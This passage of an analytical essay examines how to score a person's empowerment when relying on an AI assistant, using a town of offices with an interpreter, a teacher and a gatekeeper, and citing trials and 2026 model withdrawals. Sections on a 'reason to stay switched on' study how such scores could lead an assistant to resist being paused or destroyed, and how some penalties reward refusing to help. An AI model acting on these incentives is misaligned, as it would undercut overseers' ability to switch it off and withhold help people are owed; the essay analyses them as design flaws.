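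Finally, the model treats a commitment as a physical limit on what the robot can do, but an actual promise may be much weaker. If the interpreter's maker can cancel the promise of faithful translation with a software update, the permitted policies should include everything the maker could instruct the interpreter to do. The newcomer's worst-case score then falls from 4 bits back to 0. An assistant trained on this score would also have a reason to make unenforceable promises that the model records as binding.

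## Scoring the person with an ordinary tool in the assistant's place

A newcomer whose interpreter left town would probably download a phrase app, ask a neighbour or hire someone else. The unaided score leaves out these substitutes, and the worst-case score also assumes an assistant that gets in the way. A milder baseline replaces the assistant with an ordinary tool for the same job. No published paper appears to compute empowerment this way, so the town figures below are again calculated from the definition.

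### Making the swap

We choose a tool that the person could realistically get. As for the unaided score, we keep the current state and remove the assistant, but we then add the tool in the condition in which the person would receive it. A new phrase app, for example, contains nothing about the newcomer's past dealings unless the newcomer can load them into it. We then compute the person's capacity again over the same horizon, with use of the tool included among their actions. If the person can ignore the tool, and its presence changes nothing else, the result can't be lower than the unaided score, because the person can still do everything they could do alone.

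Suppose the newcomer's first month is over, and a common phrase app covers 4 offices that the newcomer couldn't handle on arrival and that the teacher's lessons left out. This time the gatekeeper keeps the newcomer's records in a form that nothing else can read, instead of having an exclusive agreement. Of the 16 offices, 14 deal only with people who can show their records. The exceptions are the general enquiries desk and one other office whose phrases the newcomer already knew.

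| Assistant in the first month | Unaided score | Offices within reach with the phrase app | Score with the phrase app |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| Interpreter | 2 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| Teacher | 3 bits | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| Gatekeeper | 1 bit | 2 | 1 bit |

The app does nothing for the gatekeeper's client, whose problem is the missing records and not the language.

Subtracting these scores from the assisted ones shows what each assistant adds only if the assisted scores also include the app, which anyone can download. With the app available in both calculations, the teacher's current contribution is 0 bits, the interpreter's is 1 and the gatekeeper's is 3. If the assisted score leaves out the app, the teacher, whose pupil has an assisted score of 3 bits, appears to contribute 3 − 3.58 = −0.58 bits, which wrongly implies that the lessons do harm.

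An assistant can raise the score under this baseline by keeping records in a format that other programs can open, making appointments in the client's own name, or encouraging habits that carry over, such as looking up a phrase before a visit. Relying on help that is easy to replace lowers the score very little. The paralysed woman who speaks through an eye-tracking device has an unaided score near 0, but if she could get an ordinary eye tracker from another maker and use it to make the same 16 requests, she would have 4 bits under this baseline. Her provider would lower that score only through steps such as storing her settings so that no other device could use them. For people like her, this baseline seems fairer than one that removes the assistant without a substitute.

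The same leniency hides lost skill. If the app covered all 16 offices, a client who had forgotten every phrase they knew would still score 4 bits.

### Dependence and the alternatives

The idea that alternatives reduce dependence is much older than AI assistants. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) proposed that person B depends more on person A when B cares more about the goals A helps B reach, and less when B can reach those goals elsewhere. He left the exact function to empirical research. In his account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

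Emerson's "dependence" resembles a large reliance gap, but it also accounts for the alternatives. It differs from the negative lasting effect defined earlier, because the interpreter's client can depend on the interpreter in Emerson's sense from the first day, before forgetting anything.

Emerson also treats power as a potential that need not show in every encounter, which explains why the gatekeeper's assisted score looks harmless. As long as the gatekeeper passes on every request, nobody can observe its power. That power would appear only if it demanded something the newcomer didn't want to give, such as a higher fee. Emerson thinks one way the weaker party can restore the balance is to cultivate other sources of what they need, but the unreadable records prevent the newcomer from doing this.

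Channel capacity measures only the availability half of his account. A newcomer who needs only the hospital, which the app doesn't cover, depends heavily on the interpreter but still scores 3 bits with the app. A goal-attainment measure would show this dependence if the hospital were the only goal on its list.

In bargaining theory, a party's *outside option* is what it can get by breaking off talks and going elsewhere. The person's score with an ordinary tool resembles an outside option, but a better tool doesn't necessarily get the person better terms from the assistant's owner. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared two ways of predicting a deal. The conventional method treats the outside option as the payoff if the parties disagree. Suppose an interpreting company and its client have €10 of benefit to divide, the company has no alternative, and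 the client could get €4 of benefit from an app. In the method's simplest version, the client receives the €4 plus half of the remaining €6, or €7 in total.

The other method analyses the offers that the parties would make to each other. If they are equally patient and would split the money evenly without the app, the client gets €5. A threat to leave for an app worth €4 isn't credible, so the app makes no difference until it is worth more than €5. This analysis predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it, and the prediction did well in the experiment compared with the conventional one. A better phrase app can therefore raise the newcomer's score immediately without changing how the interpreting company treats them.

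### How much the choice of tool matters

The interpreter's client has 2 bits with no tool, 3 with the phrase app and 4 with a rival interpreter that covers all 16 offices. The teacher's pupil also has 4 bits with the rival, so the lessons no longer make a difference. The gatekeeper's client has 1 bit in every case, because the rival can't read the records either. A strong tool is probably better for testing whether an assistant has locked its client in, since the lock is then the only obstacle, but measuring the person's own skill requires a weak one.

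A randomized trial shows why this choice matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet group, which had search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and read-only access to forums, but no language models or AI summaries of search results. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

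Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a useful effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

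The trial measured goal attainment rather than bits, but its comparator was an ordinary tool, the internet, which both groups had. A comparison with people who had no tools would have measured the combined effect of the internet and the models on a beginner with only a list of materials and a statement of the aim. Hong and colleagues provided no protocols or technical instruction, so a group without tools would quite possibly have produced no completions. The 5.2 per cent completion rate with the models would then have looked like a success for them, even though the internet group did about as well without them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model.

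Users' own estimates would not have answered the question. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with the models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

The trial differs from this baseline in one respect. The baseline keeps the person's current state, but the internet group had never worked on these tasks with a model. Measuring what the models' users could do with the internet alone would require taking the models away from them at the end. By then, they might have picked up useful techniques, or they might never have learned to find a good protocol by themselves.

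### A comparator that ages

Ordinary tools improve, so a baseline described only as "a small model that anyone can run" changes over time. RedMonk (2026) compares two small language models of about the same size on a set of primary-school maths problems. A Llama model from July 2023 scored 15 per cent, while a Granite model from May 2026 scored 93 per cent. The same description would have meant a model that was nearly guessing in 2023 and a competent maths helper three years later.

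Suppose the comparator is instead the best *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far such models lagged behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better, according to an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag averaged four months, or six under a stricter rule that the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

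*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer released it on 4 November. The model hadn't changed, but the lag grew by 29 days because the date of comparison moved.

Assuming a standard lag can't correct for this drift, because the lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and measures that stop developers from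 training on closed models' outputs.

If the comparator is "the best open model available", a person's score can therefore rise while the person and their assistant stay exactly the same. It can even rise while the person gets worse. Suppose the interpreter's client forgets the phrases for 2 of their 4 offices over a year, while the makers of the phrase app extend it from 4 offices to all 16. At the start, the client could reach 4 + 4 = 8 offices with the app, or 3 bits. At the end, they can reach 16, or 4 bits. To separate the two changes, we score the client's new state $s_1$ with the old app first:

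$$\mathcal{E}(s_1, \text{new}) - \mathcal{E}(s_0, \text{old}) = [\mathcal{E}(s_1, \text{old}) - \mathcal{E}(s_0, \text{old})] + [\mathcal{E}(s_1, \text{new}) - \mathcal{E}(s_1, \text{old})]$$

With the old app, the client could now reach only 2 + 4 = 6 offices, or 2.58 bits. The client's forgetting lowered the score by 0.42 bits, and the better app raised it by 1.42. Comparing only the two yearly scores would show a gain of 1 bit but not the client's loss.

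### Naming and dating the tool

AI companies have used baselines from a particular year to track capabilities that could cause severe harm, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to a "baseline of tools available in 2021". The threshold for AI self-improvement refers to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

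Tying the baseline to a date stops it from drifting but leaves much about the tools unspecified. The internet group in Hong and colleagues' trial had roughly the kinds of tools that existed in 2021, but with four more years of videos and web pages. Two auditors reconstructing "tools available in 2021" could easily choose different sets.

It would be better to fix a particular product, version and date before computing any scores, for example the free edition of a named phrase app as of 1 March 2026, on the newcomer's own phone. Otherwise, a developer could choose a strong tool to make clients look independent, or a weak one to make the assistant look valuable. The auditor should keep this comparator to track the person over time. A second score, using a current tool that is also named and dated, is needed to measure what the person could fall back on now, because the original app may have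 improved or become unavailable.

The specification should include how long it takes to switch, because the person has only the unaided channel until the tool is ready. If the newcomer needs ten days to set up and get used to the phrase app, they can still reach 8 offices within the month. But for a permit due in a week, they have only the 4 offices they can handle alone, or 2 bits. Delay also affects how serious the gatekeeper's lock looks. If the authorities can reissue the missing records in six weeks, the gatekeeper's client has 1 bit over one month but 3 bits over three months, leaving aside any phrases they learn in the meantime. The auditor should report the six weeks alongside the score.

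Emerson says that any assessment of dependence must include the cost of the alternatives. In his example, other job offers make an employee less dependent on their current employer if taking one costs little. Channel capacity has no term for cost, but a modeller can put the person's money into the state. A rival interpreter who charges €200 a month then adds nothing to the score of a newcomer with €50. A newcomer with €250 can hire the rival but has only €50 left for the fees some of the offices charge, so the score should count only the offices they can still afford.

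## Scoring the person when the assistant may later be unavailable

The unaided score applies to a newcomer who has certainly lost their interpreter, and the assisted score to one who will certainly keep theirs. Most people who rely on help are somewhere in between. Their interpreter is usually available but could break down, raise the fee or leave town. To score them, we have to combine the two numbers, and the result depends on how likely the loss is and who finds out about it in time.

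### The expected score

The *chance of loss*, $q$, is the probability that the assistant is unavailable when the person needs it. The simplest combined score weights the two cases by their probabilities:

$$\mathcal{E}_q = (1-q)\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{assisted}} + q\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{unaided}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{assisted}} - q\,G$$

Here $G$ is the reliance gap. The table applies the formula to the newcomer's second month in the town, with the gatekeeper's exclusive agreement in force.

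| Chance of loss | Interpreter | Gatekeeper | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.8 bits | 3.6 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.25 | 3.5 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.5 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Any chance of loss $q$ above zero breaks the tie between the interpreter and the gatekeeper. But the gatekeeper still scores higher than the teacher whenever $q$ is below 0.25. At $q = 0.1$, swapping the teacher for the gatekeeper raises the score by 0.6 bits, even though the newcomer cannot then reach any office alone. The score can therefore still reward dependence when the chance of loss is small.

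The expected score handles the paralysed woman with the eye-tracking device better than the unaided score did. At $q = 0.1$ she scores 3.6 bits with the device and about 0 without it, so whoever provides the device gets credit. But like the two scores it combines, the expected score doesn't distinguish her from the gatekeeper's client, who also scores 3.6 bits.

The chance of loss, $q$, must be measured for the times when the person needs help. If an interpreter is unavailable only one day in a hundred, but always on the day permits are due, then $q$ is 1 for permits.

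In the formula, the assistant is either there for the whole month or gone for the whole month. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest a running risk instead. At every step the robot has a chance $\delta$ of breaking down, after which it does nothing, either for a while or for good. They recommend a $\delta$ larger than $1-\gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor for future human power. To compare this with the town, we can convert $\delta$ into a $q$. If breakdowns are permanent, the share of the discounted future that the person spends without the robot is

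$$q = \frac{\gamma_r\,\delta}{1-\gamma_r+\gamma_r\,\delta}$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the value in their grid test, and $\delta = 0.01$, $q$ is almost exactly one half. This puts the gatekeeper a full bit below the teacher and brings the interpreter down to the teacher's level. With $\delta = 0.001$, $q$ is only 0.09 and the gatekeeper again scores higher than the teacher. The 2025 paper says that the added risk "will prevent" policies that make people depend on the robot too much, while Heitzig and Potham's 2026 successor says that it "should". The more cautious wording seems right because the effect depends heavily on $\delta$.

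The comparison also depends on how the scorer values different amounts of power. An average in bits treats a fall from 1 bit to 0 the same as a fall from 4 bits to 3. In the 2025 paper, the robot's reward for one person with $W$ bits of power is $-2^{-\xi\eta W}$, which gives much more weight to the last bits. If we put the town's scores into this reward, with the grid test's settings of $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 1.1$, the gatekeeper beats the teacher only when $q$ is below about 6 per cent, instead of 25. The interpreter, whose client keeps 2 bits in the worst case, still beats the teacher up to about 32 per cent. This weighting penalises the gatekeeper far more than the interpreter, which is what we want, but a gatekeeper that fails one month in fifty would still score higher than the teacher.

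### Who knows whether the assistant is there

The expected score averages two capacities. As with the coin-tossing messenger, averaging the channels first gives a different answer.

Suppose the newcomer wants to go either to the hospital or to the general enquiries desk. With the interpreter, they can reach whichever they choose, so their empowerment is 1 bit. Without the interpreter, they end up at the desk whatever they choose, so their empowerment is 0 bits. At $q = 0.5$, the average of the two capacities is 0.5 bits.

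Now suppose the outcome records only where the newcomer ended up. A newcomer at the hospital must have chosen it. A newcomer at the desk may have chosen the desk, or may have chosen the hospital on a day without the interpreter. Engineers call this a Z-channel, after the shape of its diagram, and its capacity is

$$C = \log_2\left(1 + (1-q)\,q^{\,q/(1-q)}\right)$$

| Chance of loss | Average of the two capacities | Capacity of the averaged channel | Worst case |
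|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 bits | 0.76 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.50 bits | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |

The three columns differ in what they assume about knowledge. The average of the capacities assumes that the newcomer knows in advance whether the interpreter will come, and that the outcome records whether it came. Advance knowledge doesn't change the score in this example, because both choices lead to the desk when the interpreter doesn't come. The score is 0.5 bits if the outcome records whether the interpreter came and 0.32 bits if it doesn't.

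In the full town, advance knowledge helps because a newcomer who knows the interpreter is away can pick one of the 4 familiar offices. At $q = 0.1$, the score is 3.80 bits if the newcomer knows in advance and the outcome records whether the interpreter is present. It falls to 3.71 if the newcomer has to choose before finding out, and to 3.63 if the outcome also doesn't record whether the interpreter is present. A scorer who takes the complete future state as the outcome includes this record automatically, but one who counts only offices leaves it out, perhaps without noticing.

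The average of a person's capacity with the assistant and without it is a reasonable score if they learn in the morning that the assistant will be absent and can change their plans. That score is too high for someone who has to commit months ahead, such as a newcomer who leases a shop they can run only with an interpreter.

The worst-case column needs no probability. It takes the lower of the assisted and unaided scores. In the town this is always the unaided score, so interpreters score just as poorly under it. It considers only whether the assistant is present, unlike the rule that assumes the worst permitted action. It suits cases in which nobody can estimate $q$ or a single failure would be disastrous.

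A goal-attainment measure accounts for the chance of loss separately for each goal. Without discounting, the newcomer is certain to reach the desk and has a chance of $1-q$ of reaching the hospital, so with $\zeta = 2$ their power is $\log_2(1 + (1-q)^2)$. At $q = 0.5$ this happens to equal the Z-channel's 0.32 bits, but at $q = 0.1$ it is 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the Z-channel. The goal-attainment measure doesn't depend on whether an onlooker could work out what the newcomer wanted, so it is easier to interpret when the question is whether people will get what they need.

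### A reason to stay switched on

If an assistant is rewarded with the expected score and can influence $q$, it has a reason to keep itself running. Because the score is $\mathcal{E}_{\text{assisted}} - qG$, lowering $q$ by some amount raises the score by $G$ times that amount, so the incentive is strongest for the assistant whose client would lose the most without it. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the interpreter's score by 0.1 bits and the gatekeeper's by 0.2, and leaves the teacher's unchanged.

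The interpreter could also shrink the gap by teaching its client the phrases for all 12 unfamiliar offices. At $q = 0.1$, this would raise the unaided score to 4 bits and the expected score from 3.8 to 4. The interpreter could add the same 0.2 bits by making itself perfectly reliable. Since both options raise the expected score equally, an optimising assistant would choose the one that takes fewer resources, and for software, running a second server probably takes fewer than giving that many lessons. Once $q$ is near zero, the lessons would add almost nothing to the expected score.

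A second server does no harm, but $q$ covers every reason for the assistant's absence, including a decision by the client or a regulator to turn it off. One fix is to exclude absences that the client chose, since a client who can dismiss the interpreter and call it back has lost nothing. But absences that other people impose would still count, and some of those people may have good safety reasons.

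Heitzig and Potham (2025) give an example in which a person can pause or destroy a robot unless it disables the buttons. They conclude that such robots would sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, but that it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, because the robots would refuse only when doing so increases total human power. They measure power as an effective number of attainable goals. Suppose the person has 100 such goals with the robot's help, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that they pause the robot and a 1 per cent chance that they destroy it. The robot then always disables the destroy button, and it also disables the pause button if the person would have only about one goal without the robot. If the chance of destruction is 0.1 per cent a step, the robot leaves both buttons working, provided the person would keep about 92 of the 100 goals without the robot.

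The calculation in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper shows the role of the reliance gap more clearly. (The paper states the powers in bits, but its formulas treat them as numbers of goals.) When the gap $d$ is small compared with the person's total power, the robot prefers a working pause button to no working buttons if

$$p\,\gamma_r\,d < 1$$

where $p$ is the chance of a pause at each step. On the left is the same product as before, the chance of loss times the gap. The 1 on the right is the extra goal that a working button gives the person, namely the ability to pause the robot. With 100 goals with help and 90 without, the robot tolerates a pause chance of up to about 9 per cent a step. With 50 goals without help, the paper's exact formulas put the limit at about 1 per cent.

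To remove this incentive, the scorer could fix $q$ in advance, at 0.1 for example, regardless of what the assistant does. Hiding the off switch would then leave the score unchanged, while each bit of lasting skill would still add 0.1. But a fixed $q$ reflects how much the scorer values independence and is no longer a forecast, so it gives no credit for real reliability. An interpreter that is away half the time gets the same score as one that is always available. An auditor who only reports a person's situation should therefore estimate the real $q$, while a fixed $q$ seems safer for training.

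Even a fixed $q$ removes the incentive only within a single score, because an assistant that has to raise the client's score every month can't do so once it has actually been switched off. The running risk $\delta$ is also a fixed chance of losing the assistant, added on top of the buttons. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a robot that never breaks down can expect to help for 100 discounted steps. Adding $\delta = 0.01$ reduces this to about 50, so preventing its own destruction is worth about half as much as before, though that may still be a lot. The scorer could also give later months the same score whether or not the assistant is on, but a person whose assistant was gone would then get credit for help they no longer received.

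### Withdrawals in 2026

Two recent kinds of withdrawal show what an estimate of $q$ would have to cover. The first began as a dispute between companies. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. It also said it would supply no future models to Cursor.

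The cut-off never happened. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that on 12 November OpenAI temporarily extended access without saying for how long. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and opens its most advanced model, Astra, to more developers. The companies haven't published the financial terms or explained the new safeguards in detail.

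In September, a developer who took the announcement at face value would have put $q$ close to 1 for the second half of November, but no loss occurred. The estimate may still have been reasonable, and the threat still affected any developer who spent October moving to another model.

The reliance gap was probably small for most users. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic. After the planned cut-off, users could also have reached the models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, so a score that removes OpenAI's models altogether would have overstated the loss.

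Scheduled retirements are more predictable. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI gave six months' notice before removing these models from its API. From the shutdown date, requests to the models return an error and customers' fine-tuned versions stop working. OpenAI recommends newer, more capable replacements, but switching from GPT-5 mini to its replacement quadruples the price of input and raises the price of output by 150 per cent. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google instead set 1 December as the date to start automatically redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models, which can change the answers, speed and price.

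The value of $q$ depends on how we define "the assistant". Over a one-year horizon starting in June 2026, GPT-5 has a $q$ of 1, because its last day falls within the year. For "an OpenAI model at least as capable as GPT-5", $q$ is close to 0. Someone who just asks questions will want the broader definition, while a clinic that has trained its own version of the model and tested it for a year will want the narrower one. $q$ doesn't cover Google's rerouting, which leaves an assistant available but changes how it behaves, so the scorer has to compute a new assisted score for that case.

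When we know the date the assistant will become unavailable, we can put it in the model instead of a probability and let the person prepare. In the town, we assumed that learning the phrases for one more office takes three months of continuous practice. With six months' notice, the interpreter's client could learn the phrases for two more offices before the interpreter left and would then have $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits instead of 2. With 76 days' notice, they couldn't finish learning the phrases for one. The unaided score in the formula should therefore describe the person at the end of the notice period. For the gatekeeper's client, notice is useful only if it also gives them time to leave the exclusive agreement.

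These cases don't provide a general value for $q$. A count of withdrawals means little without a count of the services that continued, and a dispute after a takeover has little in common with a published retirement calendar. $q$ may also depend on the reliance gap. Clubic relays a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI had little interest in abandoning such a popular tool while trying to increase its revenue. If that is right, widespread reliance on a service can make it harder to withdraw, and this dependence then makes the expected score look better.

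### Trust and control at another's pleasure

At $q = 0.01$, the interpreter's client has 3.98 bits, the gatekeeper's client 3.96 and the teacher's pupil 3. A person who relies on a dependable assistant therefore gets almost the same expected score as one who can do the same things alone. This is often sensible. Few people can purify their own drinking water, but it would be odd to say that people with a reliable public supply have hardly any control over whether they have a drink.

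The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the score of 3.96 bits in the gatekeeper example. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends an account of freedom as *non-domination*, on which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. In the standard example, a slave is unfree even if a kindly master lets them do as they please all their life. By the same reasoning, the gatekeeper's client has 4 bits only because the gatekeeper allows it, and making withdrawal less likely doesn't change that.

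Pettit's later argument about ingratiation applies directly to the formula. If a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, a servant could become free by flattering the master. Similarly, if the newcomer reduces $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 by flattering the gatekeeper or paying it a little extra each month, the expected score rises from 3.6 to 3.96 bits. But the gatekeeper has as much power over the newcomer as before, and the newcomer now has to keep it happy.

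Defenders of a more traditional view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a good measure of freedom already captures this because it covers combinations of actions. The newcomer can visit the hospital or refuse the extra payment, but perhaps not both. We can measure this loss without a theory of domination by including the refusal in the channel's outcome. A newcomer who needs nobody's permission can reach any of 16 offices and either refuse or pay, which makes 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. If the gatekeeper drops anyone who refuses, its client has 16 outcomes with payment and 1 without, or 4.09 bits.

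However, it shows up only if the gatekeeper would retaliate. If the gatekeeper would tolerate a refusal, the client also has 32 outcomes and 5 bits. Carter and Kramer's kind of measure depends on what the powerful party would do, while Pettit's account depends on what it could do with impunity. For an AI system, what it could do may be easier to determine, since a system's permissions are usually easier to inspect than its future behaviour. The question of what it could do also applies to the system's maker, which can change that behaviour with an update.

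An enforceable commitment lets a person rely on others without being at their mercy. Pettit doesn't count every power to interfere as domination. He distinguishes power that is subject to rules and that the affected person can contest from power that its holder can use at will. If the newcomer has a contract that a court will enforce, they can demand the interpreter's help and, on this view, can reasonably count those bits as their own while the contract lasts. With 76 days' guaranteed notice, a score over one month can include the interpreter's help in full, apart from the risk of accidents, but a score over six months can't.

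The Cursor dispute shows why it matters who holds the commitment. The developers who used Cursor were not party to its contract with OpenAI. Between 12 November and 2 December, they could still use OpenAI's existing models as before, on an extension with no stated end. Their assisted score was therefore unchanged, but all of it depended on access that OpenAI could apparently end at any time.

A promise of permanent availability would go too far. If an assistant is bound never to stop helping, nobody may switch it off, which is the problem a fixed $q$ was meant to avoid. It is better to bind the provider than the assistant. The provider could promise notice, records in a format that other programs can read, and a replacement if it has to shut the assistant down. These promises would leave the person with more after losing the assistant, without giving anyone a reason to keep a faulty system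 running.

Even a perfectly enforceable contract can't prevent a server fire, and a bankrupt provider may owe its clients compensation but can no longer translate for them. It therefore makes sense to use $q$ only for accidents and other events that nobody chooses. For withdrawals that someone could choose, an auditor can state how long the commitment to provide the assistant lasts, whom it binds and whether the person can enforce it, without estimating how likely anyone is to withdraw the assistant.

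## Combining the scores and testing them for dependence

An auditor who has computed a person's empowerment under several baselines still has to decide whether the assistant is acceptable. A developer who wants to train on the scores needs a single number. Both need a rule for combining the scores, but some obvious rules allow the gatekeeper or forbid the interpreter.

### The town under every baseline

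The table gives the newcomer's scores in bits. The last two rows are for a month one year after arrival, and the other rows are for the second month in the town. The gatekeeper's exclusive agreement is in force throughout.

| Assumption about the assistant | No assistant | Interpreter | Teacher | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as it actually does (assisted) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vanishes now (unaided) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
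| Was never there | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Follows a snapshot of its current policy | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Follows its average behaviour, ignoring requests | 2 | 2.32 | 3 | 0 |
| Takes the worst action, with no commitments | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives way to an ordinary phrase app | 3 | 3 | 3.58 | 0 |
| Is unavailable with probability 0.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.6 |
| After a year: assisted | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After a year: unaided | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

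The gatekeeper scores 0 with the phrase app because no app can get round an exclusive agreement. (The earlier figure of 1 bit was for a gatekeeper that kept unreadable records instead.)

The interpreter scores at least as high as the gatekeeper in every row, so any sensible combination of the scores will rank it at least as high. Its ranking against the teacher is much less clear, because it scores higher than the teacher when it can respond to requests but lower when it can't. Compared with having no assistant, the gatekeeper is 2 bits better by the assisted score and 2 bits worse by the unaided score, so whether it ranks higher depends on how a rule trades off the two scores.

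### A limit on smooth scores

A smooth score that always rises with extra help must sometimes let that help offset a loss of independence. The argument here is derived from the definitions, and no published paper appears to make it for a person and an assistant.

Let $F(a,u)$ be the combined score of someone with $a$ bits of assisted and $u$ bits of unaided empowerment. Suppose that $F$ rises strictly with $a$ and varies continuously with $u$. If the assistant raises $a$ to $a'$ and leaves $u$ alone, the score rises:

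$$F(a',u) > F(a,u)$$

Because $F$ is continuous in $u$, a small enough fall from $u$ to $u'$ costs less than the assistant has just gained. So there is some $u' < u$ with

$$F(a',u') > F(a,u)$$

The combined score is then higher although the person can do less alone. This holds for any gain in assisted empowerment, however small.

A rule can avoid this only by ignoring assisted empowerment, at least in some situations, or by giving up continuity, for example by ruling out every situation below a fixed floor.

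The argument assumes that the person has some unaided empowerment to lose and can lose it in small amounts. In the town, someone who goes from 4 offices to 3 loses 0.42 bits at once, so a rule that allowed only smaller losses would always rule this out. Reliability can decline in smaller steps, as when a newcomer starts to mix up phrases once in a hundred visits.

The argument also doesn't show that the acceptable loss is large. Heitzig and Potham faced a similar problem when they combined the power of several people into one number. One of their axioms requires that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started with the same power. Their formula is continuous and still satisfies this axiom:

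$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects whoever has the least power. The result is a *soft minimum*, which stays close to the smallest value but rises a little when the others do. At $\xi = 1$, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any increase for one other person who also started at 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong protection may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

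We can apply the same formula to the assisted and unaided scores of a single person, which Heitzig and Potham don't do. With $\xi = 1$, the combined score is $-\log_2(2^{-a} + 2^{-u})$. This gives 2 for the teacher, 1.68 for the interpreter, 1 for no assistant and −0.09 for the gatekeeper. A newcomer who starts with 2 bits on both scores has a combined score of 1. Since the combined score is always below $u$, no improvement in assistance can make up for a fall in $u$ to 1 bit or less. This limit also holds over a long series of small trades if each one must raise the combined score. The newcomer could still lose almost half of the offices they can handle alone. Raising $\xi$ to 2 reduces the largest acceptable loss from 1 bit to half a bit.

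### Sums, penalties and priorities

The simplest combination is a **weighted sum**, $(1-w)\,a + w\,u$. It has the same form as the expected score, with a chosen weight $w$ in place of the chance of loss. At $w = 0.1$, one extra bit of assisted empowerment offsets a loss of up to 9 bits of unaided empowerment. At $w = 0.6$, the gatekeeper scores 1.6, less than the 2 bits of a newcomer without an assistant. But if the town had 64 offices and the gatekeeper opened all of them, it would score 2.4 and again beat the newcomer. At any weight below 1, a capable enough gatekeeper can outscore the newcomer even though its client has 0 bits alone. The soft minimum doesn't have this problem, because it always gives such a client a negative combined score.

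A designer who worries about dependence might instead subtract a **penalty for the reliance gap**:

$$a - \lambda(a-u) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,u$$

For $\lambda$ below 1, this is the weighted sum again. At $\lambda = 1$ only the unaided score remains, and above 1 any help that ends when the assistant leaves lowers the assistant's score. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the interpreter scores 1, compared with 2 for no assistant, although it has taken nothing from the newcomer. It could raise its score to 2 by refusing to translate.

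Squaring the gap makes the penalty gentler for small gaps but doesn't remove the incentive to help less. Suppose the score is $a - (a-u)^2/2$. An interpreter that translates at all 12 unfamiliar offices scores 4 − 2 = 2. If it translates at only 4 of them, the newcomer has 3 bits with help and the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The interpreter therefore scores highest by refusing to translate at the other 8 offices.

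Taking **the smaller of the two scores** avoids trading one against the other, because assisted empowerment has no effect once it exceeds unaided empowerment. This rule detects an assistant that gets in the way, such as the coin-tossing messenger. But like the unaided score, it doesn't count the help that the interpreter or the paralysed woman's device provides.

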